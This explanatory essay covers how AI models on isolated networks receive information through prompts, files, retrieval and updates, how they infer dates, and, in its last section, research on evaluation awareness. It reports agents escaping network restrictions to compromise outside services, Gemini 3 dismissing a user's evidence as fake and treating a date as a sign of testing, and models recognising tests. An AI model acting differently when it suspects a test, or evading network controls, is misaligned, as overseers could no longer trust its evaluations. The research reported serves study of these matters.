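# How user inputs and retrieved documents inform AI systems that have no network access

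## What an AI system without a network connection still receives

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Most people use these models over the internet, and many models can search the web while they answer. Some organisations, including government agencies, instead run a model on their own machines, with no connection it could use to fetch or send data by itself. This is called network isolation. If the whole computer network is also physically separate from the public internet, the separation is called an air gap.

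Network isolation leaves a good deal open. Suppose a county planning office runs a chatbot on a server in its basement, with no internet connection. A clerk types a question about a building permit, attaches the application as a PDF and reads the reply. Everything the model had to go on came from outside the server at some point. Any route by which outside information reaches the system is an inbound channel, and the basement chatbot has these:

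- The operator's standing instructions, or system prompt. The chat software places this text before the user's first message in every conversation. It might name the office and list the forms in use this year.
- The user's messages, including whatever they mention in passing: a name, a deadline, a complaint about the snow.
- Uploaded files. A PDF or a photograph brings its visible contents and also its metadata, the data in a file that describe it, such as its date, author, device or revision history. Whether the metadata gets as far as the model depends on the software that converts the file. Some converters pass on the page text and drop the rest.
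- Clock readings. The server has a clock, and the chat software may copy the date and time into the prompt. File names and log entries often have timestamps in them too.
- Retrieved documents. The office may keep a retrieval corpus, a store of documents from which software picks the passages that best match a question and puts them in front of the model. Somebody has to load that store, and keeps loading it.
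- Notes from earlier conversations, if the software saves any.
- Updates. Now and then a technician brings in a newer model on a drive, or fine-tunes the old one, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (last year's permit decisions, say). Administrators of air-gapped systems have to download and install updates by hand, as TechTarget points out, so updates tend to come late.

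An AI system without a network connection gets the largest share of its information before its server is switched on, when the developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text. The model retains much of the information about the world in that text.

### Weights and context

All of these channels feed either the model's weights or its context. Training sets the weights, the numbers that hold the model's lasting knowledge. Everything else goes into the context, which is the text, images and files available to the model for one task. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) makes a matching distinction between parametric knowledge, which a model learns during its initial training, and contextual knowledge, which it receives while answering.

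A model acquires facts through training, without anyone entering them one by one. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text, and a model that has to continue "The capital of France is" does better if its weights somehow encode the answer. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes factual recall as a side effect of this process in an undated lesson, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

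When a user sends a message, the chat software joins the standing instructions, any saved notes, the retrieved passages, the text of any attached PDF and the conversation so far into one long input, called the context. The model uses its weights and this input to compute the next fragment of text, adds the fragment to the end, and repeats until the reply is complete. The weights don't change during this process. Anthropic compares context to a "working memory", which is accurate in one important respect, since the model keeps nothing from the context once the software clears it.

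Although the model's weights are frozen, the software around it can save information. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and the model writes it down in a note. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the software inserts the note before the user's first message. When a long conversation nearly fills the context, the software has the model summarize it and replaces the full text with the summary, which keeps the gist but loses some details. A chatbot can build up a record of an office and its staff over months this way.

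Current flagship Claude models accept up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's lesson. A planning office could include a year of council minutes with a single question.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data should end. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives one cutoff date for each model and warns that the model may lack information about later events. The date for Claude Fable 5 is January 2026.

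A single cutoff date often oversimplifies what a model knows. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates: a training data cutoff, when the data ends, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025, respectively. A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered. The published dates can also be the same. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both, for a model released on 24 July 2026.

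*Dated Data* (2024) introduced a way to estimate a model's effective cutoff for a particular source, such as Wikipedia, without access to the training data. For many models, the estimate differed drastically from the cutoff the developer had reported. This is partly because developers draw much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each dated batch of pages contains a good deal of older material. Imperfect removal of duplicate texts adds to the problem. A model's weights may therefore reflect an older version of an article than its official cutoff suggests.

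Asking the model for its cutoff does not help much either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared three kinds of date for a range of models: the cutoff the developer stated, the cutoff the model gave, and one or two boundaries the benchmark detected. Five of its rows, all for models from 2024 and 2025, illustrate the results.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected by LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|---|
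| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023, August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | none given | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | none given | July 2024 | July 2024 |

Only the last model's stated cutoff matches the latest detected boundary. The other four gave cutoffs that were too early, Claude 3 Opus by more than a year and a half. So an operator who wants to be sure that a model has no information about an event should not rely on a stated cutoff that predates it.

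### How context informs a model whose weights never change

An AI system without a network connection can still receive information about events after its training cutoff through text placed in its context. The standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its chat products include an example. The 9 November 2026 version of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the end of the model's reliable knowledge as May 2026, but also contains a notice about events in June. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended access to two newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The instructions add that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog in August and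 interpreted it as a safeguard against wrong answers about the episode.

The software also writes the current date and time into the instructions, which tell the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to somebody from that later date. All this belongs to an online product, but it resembles the basement server more than it appears to. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published version serves some chats in which web search is off. In those chats the model cannot look up what happened in June, but it can still give an accurate account.

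Anthropic's text of 30 October 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the company's latest models, and the text of 9 November lists Claude Fable 5.2 instead. If Claude Opus 5 had been asked on those two days which models were current, it would have had grounds to answer differently each time, without any retraining in between.

An outsider can't be sure whether a commercial model already had a given fact in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed that doubt for one subject by training their own models from scratch on data that excluded areas of biology that could help somebody build a weapon. The models did poorly on questions about those areas, but they could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in context.

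Context can also override what a model learned in training. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) cites several earlier studies in which models tended to rely on the text they were given over what they had memorised, depending on the relevance, length and amount of the evidence. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested this with six sets of simple facts, including national capitals, athletes' sports and company founders. When given a coherent passage built around a false answer, the models almost always repeated it.

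The planning office's system will usually use a corrected fee schedule from the retrieval corpus instead of an old figure in its weights, but it will usually use an incorrect schedule too. Errors in any inbound channel can mislead the system in the same way.

### Two aims that share the name of isolation

People who isolate an AI system may want either of two quite different things.

Operators may want to stop an AI system from sending or fetching data. A bank does not want customer records to leave the building, and a laboratory does not want an experimental model to reach other people's computers. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that such blocks failed that year, when OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got past their network restrictions and compromised four outside services.

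People may also want to keep a system ignorant of something. A researcher testing whether a model could have forecast an election needs one that has not learned the result. An examiner needs a model that has not seen the answers, and may also want it to be unable to tell that it is being tested. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model ignorant of a whole field. In each case, a network connection is only one of the ways the unwanted information could reach the system.

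Blocking a model's network access and keeping particular information from it are separate aims, and either can be achieved without the other. An employee can paste an unpublished trade secret into a chat with an air-gapped model, while a model with full web access may never receive it. The two aims also require different checks. An engineer can verify a network block by inspecting cables, radios and firewall rules. Verifying that information was kept from the model is much harder, because somebody has to review every input, including file names, and judge what a capable reader could infer, with no obvious point at which to stop.

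The cases below involve systems that are meant not to have certain information about the outside world, and they assume that the network block holds. Here, a leak is any such information that reaches the system anyway, although security engineers usually use the word for data that escapes. Whether something counts as a leak depends on what the operator intended. For example, today's date is useful in the planning office's chatbot but is a leak in a forecasting test that is set in the past.

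### Measuring information in bits

Leaks vary in size, which can be measured in bits. A bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose a letter arrives without a return address and could equally well have come from any of 16 offices. Learning which office sent it provides 4 bits, because it takes four halvings to get from 16 possibilities to 1. In general, singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, and a clue that narrows N possibilities to M yields log₂(N/M) bits.

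This counts information about a particular question, which has little to do with file size. A scan of the letter may take up millions of bits on a disk without helping to identify the sender, while a legible postmark could supply all 4 bits needed to do so.

The postmark gives a place, but a clue can carry information about a fact without stating it. If the letter has the spelling "colour", and only 4 of the 16 offices use British spelling, the possibilities shrink from 16 to 4. The reader gains 2 bits of information about the sender, even though the word doesn't refer to the sender. A word is informative in this way whenever some offices are more likely than others to use it.

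Nor does a clue have to rule anything out. Say the letter is on lined paper, and eight of the offices use lined paper three times as often as the other eight. Each of the likelier offices now has a probability of 3/32 and each of the others 1/32. The remaining uncertainty is the average of log₂(1/p) over the offices, weighted by their probabilities p:

(3/4) × log₂(32/3) + (1/4) × log₂ 32 ≈ 3.81 bits

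The reader started with 4 bits of uncertainty, so the lined paper removed about 0.19 bits. That is very little by itself, but clues that divide the offices in different ways add up, and a page of ordinary prose contains many of them. A second British spelling gives the reader almost no new information because it repeats an earlier clue.

Claude Opus 5's standing instructions are a similar example. Even without the date, they would list Claude Fable 5.2 among the current models, so a reader could conclude that Anthropic wrote them after releasing that model.

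## Language models on air-gapped government networks

Governments run real systems like the planning office's basement chatbot on networks that hold military plans and intercepted messages. They isolate these systems to keep secrets inside, but the models have to read those secrets to be useful, and someone has to bring the models onto the network.

### Microsoft's GPT-4 system for US intelligence agencies

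In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into service for the US intelligence agencies. It ran in an air-gapped cloud, on a network that only the US government could reach, as Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions and technology, told Bloomberg News that this was the company's first isolated version. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, although the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

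Without an internet connection, the model could not search the web, and nobody could update it remotely. It got new information from analysts, who could type questions and give it files to read. The University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis* reports that Roger Entner, who follows the technology industry at Recon Analytics, expected agencies to use generative AI on the phone calls, emails and other transmissions they collect. Agencies collect these around the clock, so an analyst could have given the model a report on something that happened that morning.

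### Reading files without learning from them

According to Manson, the model was "static", meaning it could read files but could not learn from them or from the open internet. Chappell worried that if a model learned from people's questions, it might later reveal the information in them.

A file that the model reads goes into its context and doesn't change its weights. Suppose that on Monday an analyst uploads a report that a general has left the capital, and asks for a summary. The software puts the report into the context, the model writes the summary, and the software clears the context. On Tuesday a colleague asks where the general is. The model has the same weights as before the upload, and the new context doesn't include the report, so each possible answer is exactly as likely as if Monday's conversation had never happened.

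Frozen weights limit how long a model has new information, but on Monday itself the model could still use the whole report. It could compare the general's journey with other movements described in the analyst's files, or with what it had learned in training about the country's politics.

The system's static design was not unusual. Commercial models generally don't learn from the files people upload, although Gizmodo said that "most AI models" do and contrasted the system with them. In the documentation for its ordinary Azure cloud service, Microsoft calls the models "stateless", meaning that they store no prompts or replies, and says it does not use either to train the base models. A developer may separately collect conversations and train a later model on them.

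The software around the model is another matter. The Azure documentation describes several features that keep information after a reply is complete. The intelligence agencies' system may have had a different set, but these show what a static model leaves open:

| What the service can keep | How the information can return |
|---|---|
| Message history | The software adds earlier messages to the context |
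| Uploaded files in a vector store | The software retrieves passages that match a later question |
| Stored pairs of prompts and replies | The customer can use them to fine-tune a model |
| A fine-tuned model | The new weights affect every later conversation |

A vector store is a searchable index of passages. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the user's question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest lists. If Monday's analyst had saved the report in a store that the whole team shared, a search based on Tuesday's question about the general would probably have found it. The model would then have answered correctly without learning from the file, because its weights would not have changed.

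Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. If an agency fine-tuned a model on its analysts' stored conversations, the model would learn from their questions, perhaps months after they asked them. It might also learn things that are not explicit in any of the examples.

Intelligence analysts don't all have permission to read the same documents, so an agency has a practical reason to keep secrets in a retrieval corpus rather than in a model's weights. Retrieval software can check who is asking before it puts a passage into the context. Brian Raymond, chief executive of the data company Unstructured, described this arrangement in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, with each analyst's job determining what he or she can retrieve. Weights don't allow this check, because everybody who uses a model trained on a report uses the weights that report helped to set.

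### Moving software and models across the gap

Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a complete cloud that a customer runs in its own building. Google describes it as a platform for organisations that require "complete physical and logical isolation". Gemini models became generally available on it in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

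To set up a completely isolated system, Google first surveys the site, and a hardware supplier then ships racks of equipment to it. To install the software, somebody downloads it on a computer with internet access, copies it to an external hard drive or thumb drive, carries the drive to the isolated network and uploads the files there. The installer also needs a checksum, a short string computed from a file's contents. If the checksum of the uploaded copy differs from the one for Google's original, the file changed along the way.

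A matching checksum confirms that the right file arrived, but not what information a model in that file contains. A new version of Gemini presumably crosses the air gap much as the rest of the software does, and it would contain whatever its weights retain from its training data, including news from the months since the previous version's cutoff. One trip with a drive could therefore add more information about the outside world than users would type in years. Google's instructions set no timetable for such trips. As with the planning office's server, the system's general knowledge gets older until someone brings in the next version.

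Smaller deliveries can go on in between. Google also makes a portable air-gapped appliance that can exchange data with the larger air-gapped clouds. Staff can load it with documents, use it offline in the field, and transfer data back when they return. The appliance can also get the time from a clock server on the customer's local network, so an isolated machine may well have the correct date. Google has also advertised a tool that searches documents already on the premises and gives the model only passages the user has permission to see.

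In May 2025, an OpenAI representative hand-delivered the weights of o3, a reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The representative arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The lab installed o3 on Venado, a supercomputer that scientists were then using for many kinds of research. By late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network.

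The lab isolated Venado further so that it could give the model more secret information. The move cut off a number of ongoing scientific projects, but it gave the chatbot access to what Vox described as some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. Vox also notes that the lab's computers have no connection to the wider internet, though the OpenAI software already contained what it had learned before it was installed.

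An agency can also replace the models on its classified networks within months. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, to use their AI on such networks (Newsmax, *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*, 2026). It was also removing Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and users of Palantir's Maven system had tried xAI's Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). These reports concern classified systems, which need not be air-gapped. Each model's weights may stay frozen while it is in use, but a newer replacement usually has a later knowledge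 cutoff.

### Training on an agency's own data

Some agencies may soon give up the static design. In June 2026 the data-analysis company Palantir introduced a system that runs NVIDIA's Nemotron models in air-gapped environments. Nemotron models have open weights, which customers can train further. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies will be able to train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

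Training can continue after a model is in use. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says agencies can "continually improve" their models on their own premises with new data and feedback, and it describes the weights as encoding an agency's "operational knowledge". In 2024, Chappell wanted nearly the opposite, a model that did not learn from its users. Both designs are consistent with an air gap, because the training data and the trained weights stay on the same isolated network. However, NVIDIA made these promises as part of a product launch and doesn't specify how often an agency would retrain.

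The Pentagon has been considering training military versions of commercial models on classified data. Until 2026, the models on its classified systems could read such data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Under the plan, an accredited data centre would train a copy of a model on the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

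OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes MIT Technology Review, which broke the story, as warning of "unique security risks". One risk is that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments used in training could, through the model's weights, influence its answers to any user, including one without clearance for those reports. An air gap would not prevent this, since both the user and the model would be inside it. An agency could train a separate model for each group of people with the same clearance, which would take considerable computing and upkeep, or it could keep the most sensitive reports in a retrieval corpus instead of training on them.

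### What a model behind an air gap can know

Microsoft's stated aim was to keep secret information from being absorbed into the model and revealed, and Google offers its isolated cloud to customers with strict rules about where their data may go. None of these vendors promises that its model will have no information about the outside world. An air gap prevents secrets from leaving over a network. Agencies buy these systems to have a model process their reports, so reports entering the system are part of its intended use, not a leak.

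A model on an air-gapped government network may know more about some current events than a public chatbot with web search. The US reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help with the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and with its attack on Iran (Engadget, *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*). No public record shows what the planners entered. But if they gave the model details of an operation in advance, it had unpublished information that no search engine could have found.

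How much information a model receives also depends on whether it is connected to an agency's other software. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, is not air-gapped, but an unnamed official complained to Vincent that it could not work inside an email inbox, so users presumably had to copy the contents of messages into it by hand. An isolated model with access to a large archive of reports could be much better informed about its agency's work.

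The model's information would be uneven, however, because analysts load what they need for their jobs, which leaves out most of the day's news. A model might be given the transcript of an intercepted call between two ministers but no report that one of them had resigned on television an hour earlier.

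## Working out the date from a prompt

A language model has no clock, and its frozen weights can't show how much time has passed since training. On an isolated network, it has to get the date from its context, and even a short conversation often contains some evidence of it.

### What each clue can show

The planning office's chatbot might receive any of these clues:

- A date in the operator's instructions. This can give the exact day, and it may be there without anybody at the office having decided to include it. Open-weight models come with a chat template, a piece of code that arranges the conversation into the format used in training. The templates of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss put the current date into the system prompt, according to earlier work cited by Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*.
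- Other facts in those instructions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a Claude model with a cutoff of November 2024. Its system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, which rules out every earlier day.
- File timestamps. The newest timestamp in an upload sets an earliest possible date for the conversation, provided the clock was right. A log that the server wrote a minute ago gives the present date, while a scan from 2019 is almost no help.
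- Scheduled events. Training data can contain the date of an election years in advance. If a clerk writes that the office will close tomorrow for the 2026 US midterms, today is 2 November 2026. "Since the midterms" gives only an earliest date, and "before the midterms" only a latest one.
- Software versions. Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, numbers its releases by year and month, so an error log that mentions Ubuntu 26.04 probably dates from April 2026 or later. Most version numbers have no date in them, and the model would have to know the release history or extrapolate from it.
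- Unfamiliar names. A minister or product that was absent from the training data suggests that the conversation is taking place after the model's cutoff. But people nearly always use a model after its cutoff, so this adds little. The name may also belong to somebody obscure or fictional.

An unfamiliar event, like an unfamiliar name, suggests that the prompt was written after the model's training cutoff, but not whether it was two months or two years after. A conversation full of unfamiliar names would point to a longer gap. A scheduled event can identify the month because its date is already in the model's training data.

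### A worked example

Suppose a model's knowledge ends in April 2025, and the present could equally well be any of the 24 months from May 2025 to April 2027. The model's uncertainty is log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits. A clerk then mentions that the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina are over. The Games took place in February 2026, so the clue rules out the first nine months and leaves 15, or about 3.91 bits. The gain is:

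log₂ 24 − log₂ 15 ≈ 4.585 − 3.907 = 0.678 bits

If the clerk also wants a permit finished before the midterms on 3 November 2026, ten possible months remain, and the model gains another 0.58 bits. If the clerk had instead complained about colleagues watching the Games at work that morning, the month would have to be February 2026, and that remark alone would provide all 4.58 bits.

A reliable timestamp settles the month, and an unreliable one can still remove most of the uncertainty. Suppose 24 months are equally likely, and a timestamp has a 90% chance of showing the right one, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other 23. The timestamp supplies 3.66 bits of information and leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty.

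Treating all months as equally likely is a simplification. Developers usually release a model some months after its training data ends, so the earliest months are less likely. Air-gapped networks receive updates late, so the later months are more likely there than for an online service.

### Where the model's own knowledge ends

The range of possible months begins at the model's cutoff, so a model that misjudges its cutoff starts the range at the wrong month. In one extreme case, *LLMLagBench* lists a declared cutoff of July 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the model gave September 2021, nearly three years earlier. The benchmark detected a boundary at September 2023, after which the share of questions the model declined to answer rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, so it still answered most questions about events it probably had little information on.

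Even the declared cutoff dates vary by source. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) lists June 2024 for gpt-oss, citing OpenAI's model card, and March 2024 for Gemma 3 27B, citing a third-party website. *LLMLagBench* lists August 2024 for the same Gemma model.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure cutoffs from outside. *Dated Data*, the 2024 study that compared reported and effective cutoffs, used successive versions of the same documents. According to Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), the researchers gave a model each version and measured its perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The point where perplexity starts to rise is an estimate of when the model's information on that subject ends.

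A newer method uses dated questions. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. A model answers without any reference material, and its accuracy is plotted by the month in which each fact became public. The researchers fit a line that starts at a high level, slopes down and ends at a low level. The boundary is the first month at the low level, though the slope can stretch over several months before it. They repeat the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how much the boundary moves. For some models it moves by more than six months, and the researchers label those results "wide".

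Models sometimes appear to have information from after their stated cutoff. GPT-4o's was October 2023, and when Paleka and colleagues asked it when Biden had met Xi in 2023, it did not identify a meeting. When a system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They point out that this may not be a leak, because the press was already discussing the visit that October and the model could have guessed the day. But a stated cutoff may cover only the first pass of training, and the ratings and conversations used later can be more recent. The weights can't contain anything from after the developer finished them, so outsiders can use the release date as the upper limit.

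### The year a model names and the year its verbs imply

Verb tense gives another estimate of where a model's training data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) tested 13 base models, which had been through only the first stage of training. It measured how likely each model was to continue openings such as "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were" rather than "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense was less likely counted as the model's implied current year. On average, this year was 0.85 years from the end of the training data, while estimates by the *Dated Data* method were off by 2.71 years. All 13 models had training data that ended in 2023 or earlier.

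The researchers also asked directly for the current year, using ten wordings. Before fine-tuning, Ai2's OLMo2 models gave different years for different wordings, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning on example conversations, they gave 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, the fine-tuned model gave 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

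They then put "The current year is" and a target year into the system prompt, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo2 model that had seen such a line during fine-tuning named the target year in 94.6% of cases. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7%. (The paper's comparison of models has 94.0% and 2.0% for the same model, which makes no difference to the conclusion.) Without that special fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Results for other models varied widely:

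| Model | Named year matched the prompt | Tense-implied year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In every model tested except Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-2B, the stated year changed the year the model named in its direct answers more reliably than it changed the model's verb tenses. In those two models, it changed tenses slightly more reliably.

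The 1.7% figure makes the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use. The small OLMo2 model's tense-implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 targets, or 3.4%. Most of the targets were decades or centuries away. An isolated model usually has to handle a date a year or two after its cutoff, and the only target of that general kind in the paper's detailed results, 2029, produced a match. But when the same model was told that it was 2041, it used tenses that implied 2024.

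Mentions of scheduled events did not help these small models much in working out the date, even where a careful reader could have identified the month. The researchers tried 29 openings that named an event without its year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Four versions of OLMo2 preferred the past tense throughout, even for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. That may be partly because sentences that begin this way are usually about the past. In another test, the base versions had to name the latest holder of a title or host of an event, and 81% of their answers were real holders or hosts that were already out of date when their training data ended.

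### How a stated year changes an answer

Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. A model that has learned both facts needs the year to choose between them. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, November 2026) examines how four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters use the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for".

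These models process a prompt in layers, and in each layer the computation for one word can draw on the words before it. The researchers blocked particular words from drawing on the year and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They found that the year affects the answer by two routes:

1. In the early and middle layers, the year changes the model's internal representation of the subject, here Ronaldo. The researchers copied this representation from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. The answer for the first year became more likely and the answer for the second less likely, while answers for other years barely changed.
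2. From the middle layers onward, the computation for the last word draws on the year directly. Later layers turn this into a preference for one answer.

The two effects are roughly additive. In three models, their sum was within 5% of the effect with both routes open, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. The route through the subject had a larger effect than the direct route on questions about who held a position, and a smaller one on questions about sports teams.

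The prompts were all in English and began with the year, and the researchers kept only facts from 2010 to 2020 that the models got right. The study therefore explains how a model uses a year to select one of several answers already in its weights. It does not cover years after the training cutoff, for which the weights may hold no answer, or dates that appear only in the operator's instructions, far from the question.

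Phan and Nguyen did test that arrangement. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which put many old addresses in a new province. At least 20 of the 67 models they tested had information about the reform in their weights. Yet 14 of those 20 or more models gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this share to as much as 100%, so the models had learned the new provinces but were not using that information to answer the plain questions.

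The position of the date mattered too. With today's date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. When models could reason first and the question itself began with an "as of" date, seven of eight never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen added this comparison after their main experiment and ran its 80 questions once per model, so the exact percentages are provisional. Still, the planning office would probably get better answers by having its software add the date to each of the clerk's questions than by relying on the system prompt.

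### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model can have a date in its context without treating that date as the present in its answers. In Vietnam's case, the models' answers usually ignored the date without disputing it, while answers from Google's Gemini 3 openly disputed it.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, and its replies kept giving the year as 2024. In a post on X that van Adrichem and colleagues cite, he wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that its replies rejected his evidence as fake images and engineered search results.

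Gemini 3's initial training data ended in 2024 and its search tool was off, so, much like a model on an isolated network, it could get news only from a user. Once Karpathy switched on Google Search, the model accepted that it was 2025 and apologised. It wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

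Good evidence can fail to persuade a reader who starts out nearly certain. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that it is 2024 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 2025. The reader then sees a screenshot that is 20 times as likely to turn up in 2025 as in 2024, when somebody would have had to fake it. This raises the odds in favour of 2025 from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 80%. But two screenshots from the same person are not independent, because somebody who fakes one would probably fake the other. Search results come from a source the user doesn't control, which might be why they persuaded Gemini 3. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 weighed the evidence this way, and a simpler possibility is that its training had made it too confident about the year.

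An earlier model, Gemini 2.5, attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine. The user noticed this in the model's reasoning and posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum in April 2025. When the user asked about the clock, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

Search didn't fully solve the problem either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* collects examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 had both the date and current search results. The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but in its reasoning it often treated the news as hypothetical. In one case, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as further evidence that the search results were simulated and the question was a test.

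## Telling a test from real use by reading the prompt

In its reasoning, Gemini 3 treated an unexpected date as a sign that it was being tested. Developers and outside researchers do run many tests on models before release, often with invented tasks and simulated users. A model without a network connection can tell these tests from real use only by what is in its context. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness, and they measure it because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with users.

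### Measuring recognition

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts (records of conversations with AI models) from 61 sources and had nine leading models classify each as a test or real use. The best overall AUROC was 0.83, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) in *EvalDetectBench*. On transcripts of AI agents, the best was 0.95.

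The researchers ask a model several questions about each transcript, such as "Was the above conversation an evaluation?", and score the transcript by the share of answers that classify it as a test. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose three tests score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and two real conversations score 0.8 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, the test has the higher score in four, the lower score in one, and the same score in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A model that labeled every transcript a test would get 0.5, because every pair would be a tie.

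Li and colleagues assembled a newer set of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and gave it to 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The transcripts and questions differ from Needham's, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

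The choice of questions affects the result. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, AUROC rose by up to 0.08. On coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the purpose was to measure performance, but nearly always answered that the task came from a benchmark. Both answers are defensible, since SWE-bench takes its tasks from real software projects.

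A transcript also contains the AI's replies, which are not information from outside. Six models judged one another's real coding sessions, and all six found Claude Opus 4.5's the most realistic. The researchers then kept only the user's first message from each session and had the judging model write its own reply. With this change, the requests sent to Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests. So these studies partly measure how models respond to the writing style of the AI's replies, a clue that a model reading a new prompt would not have.

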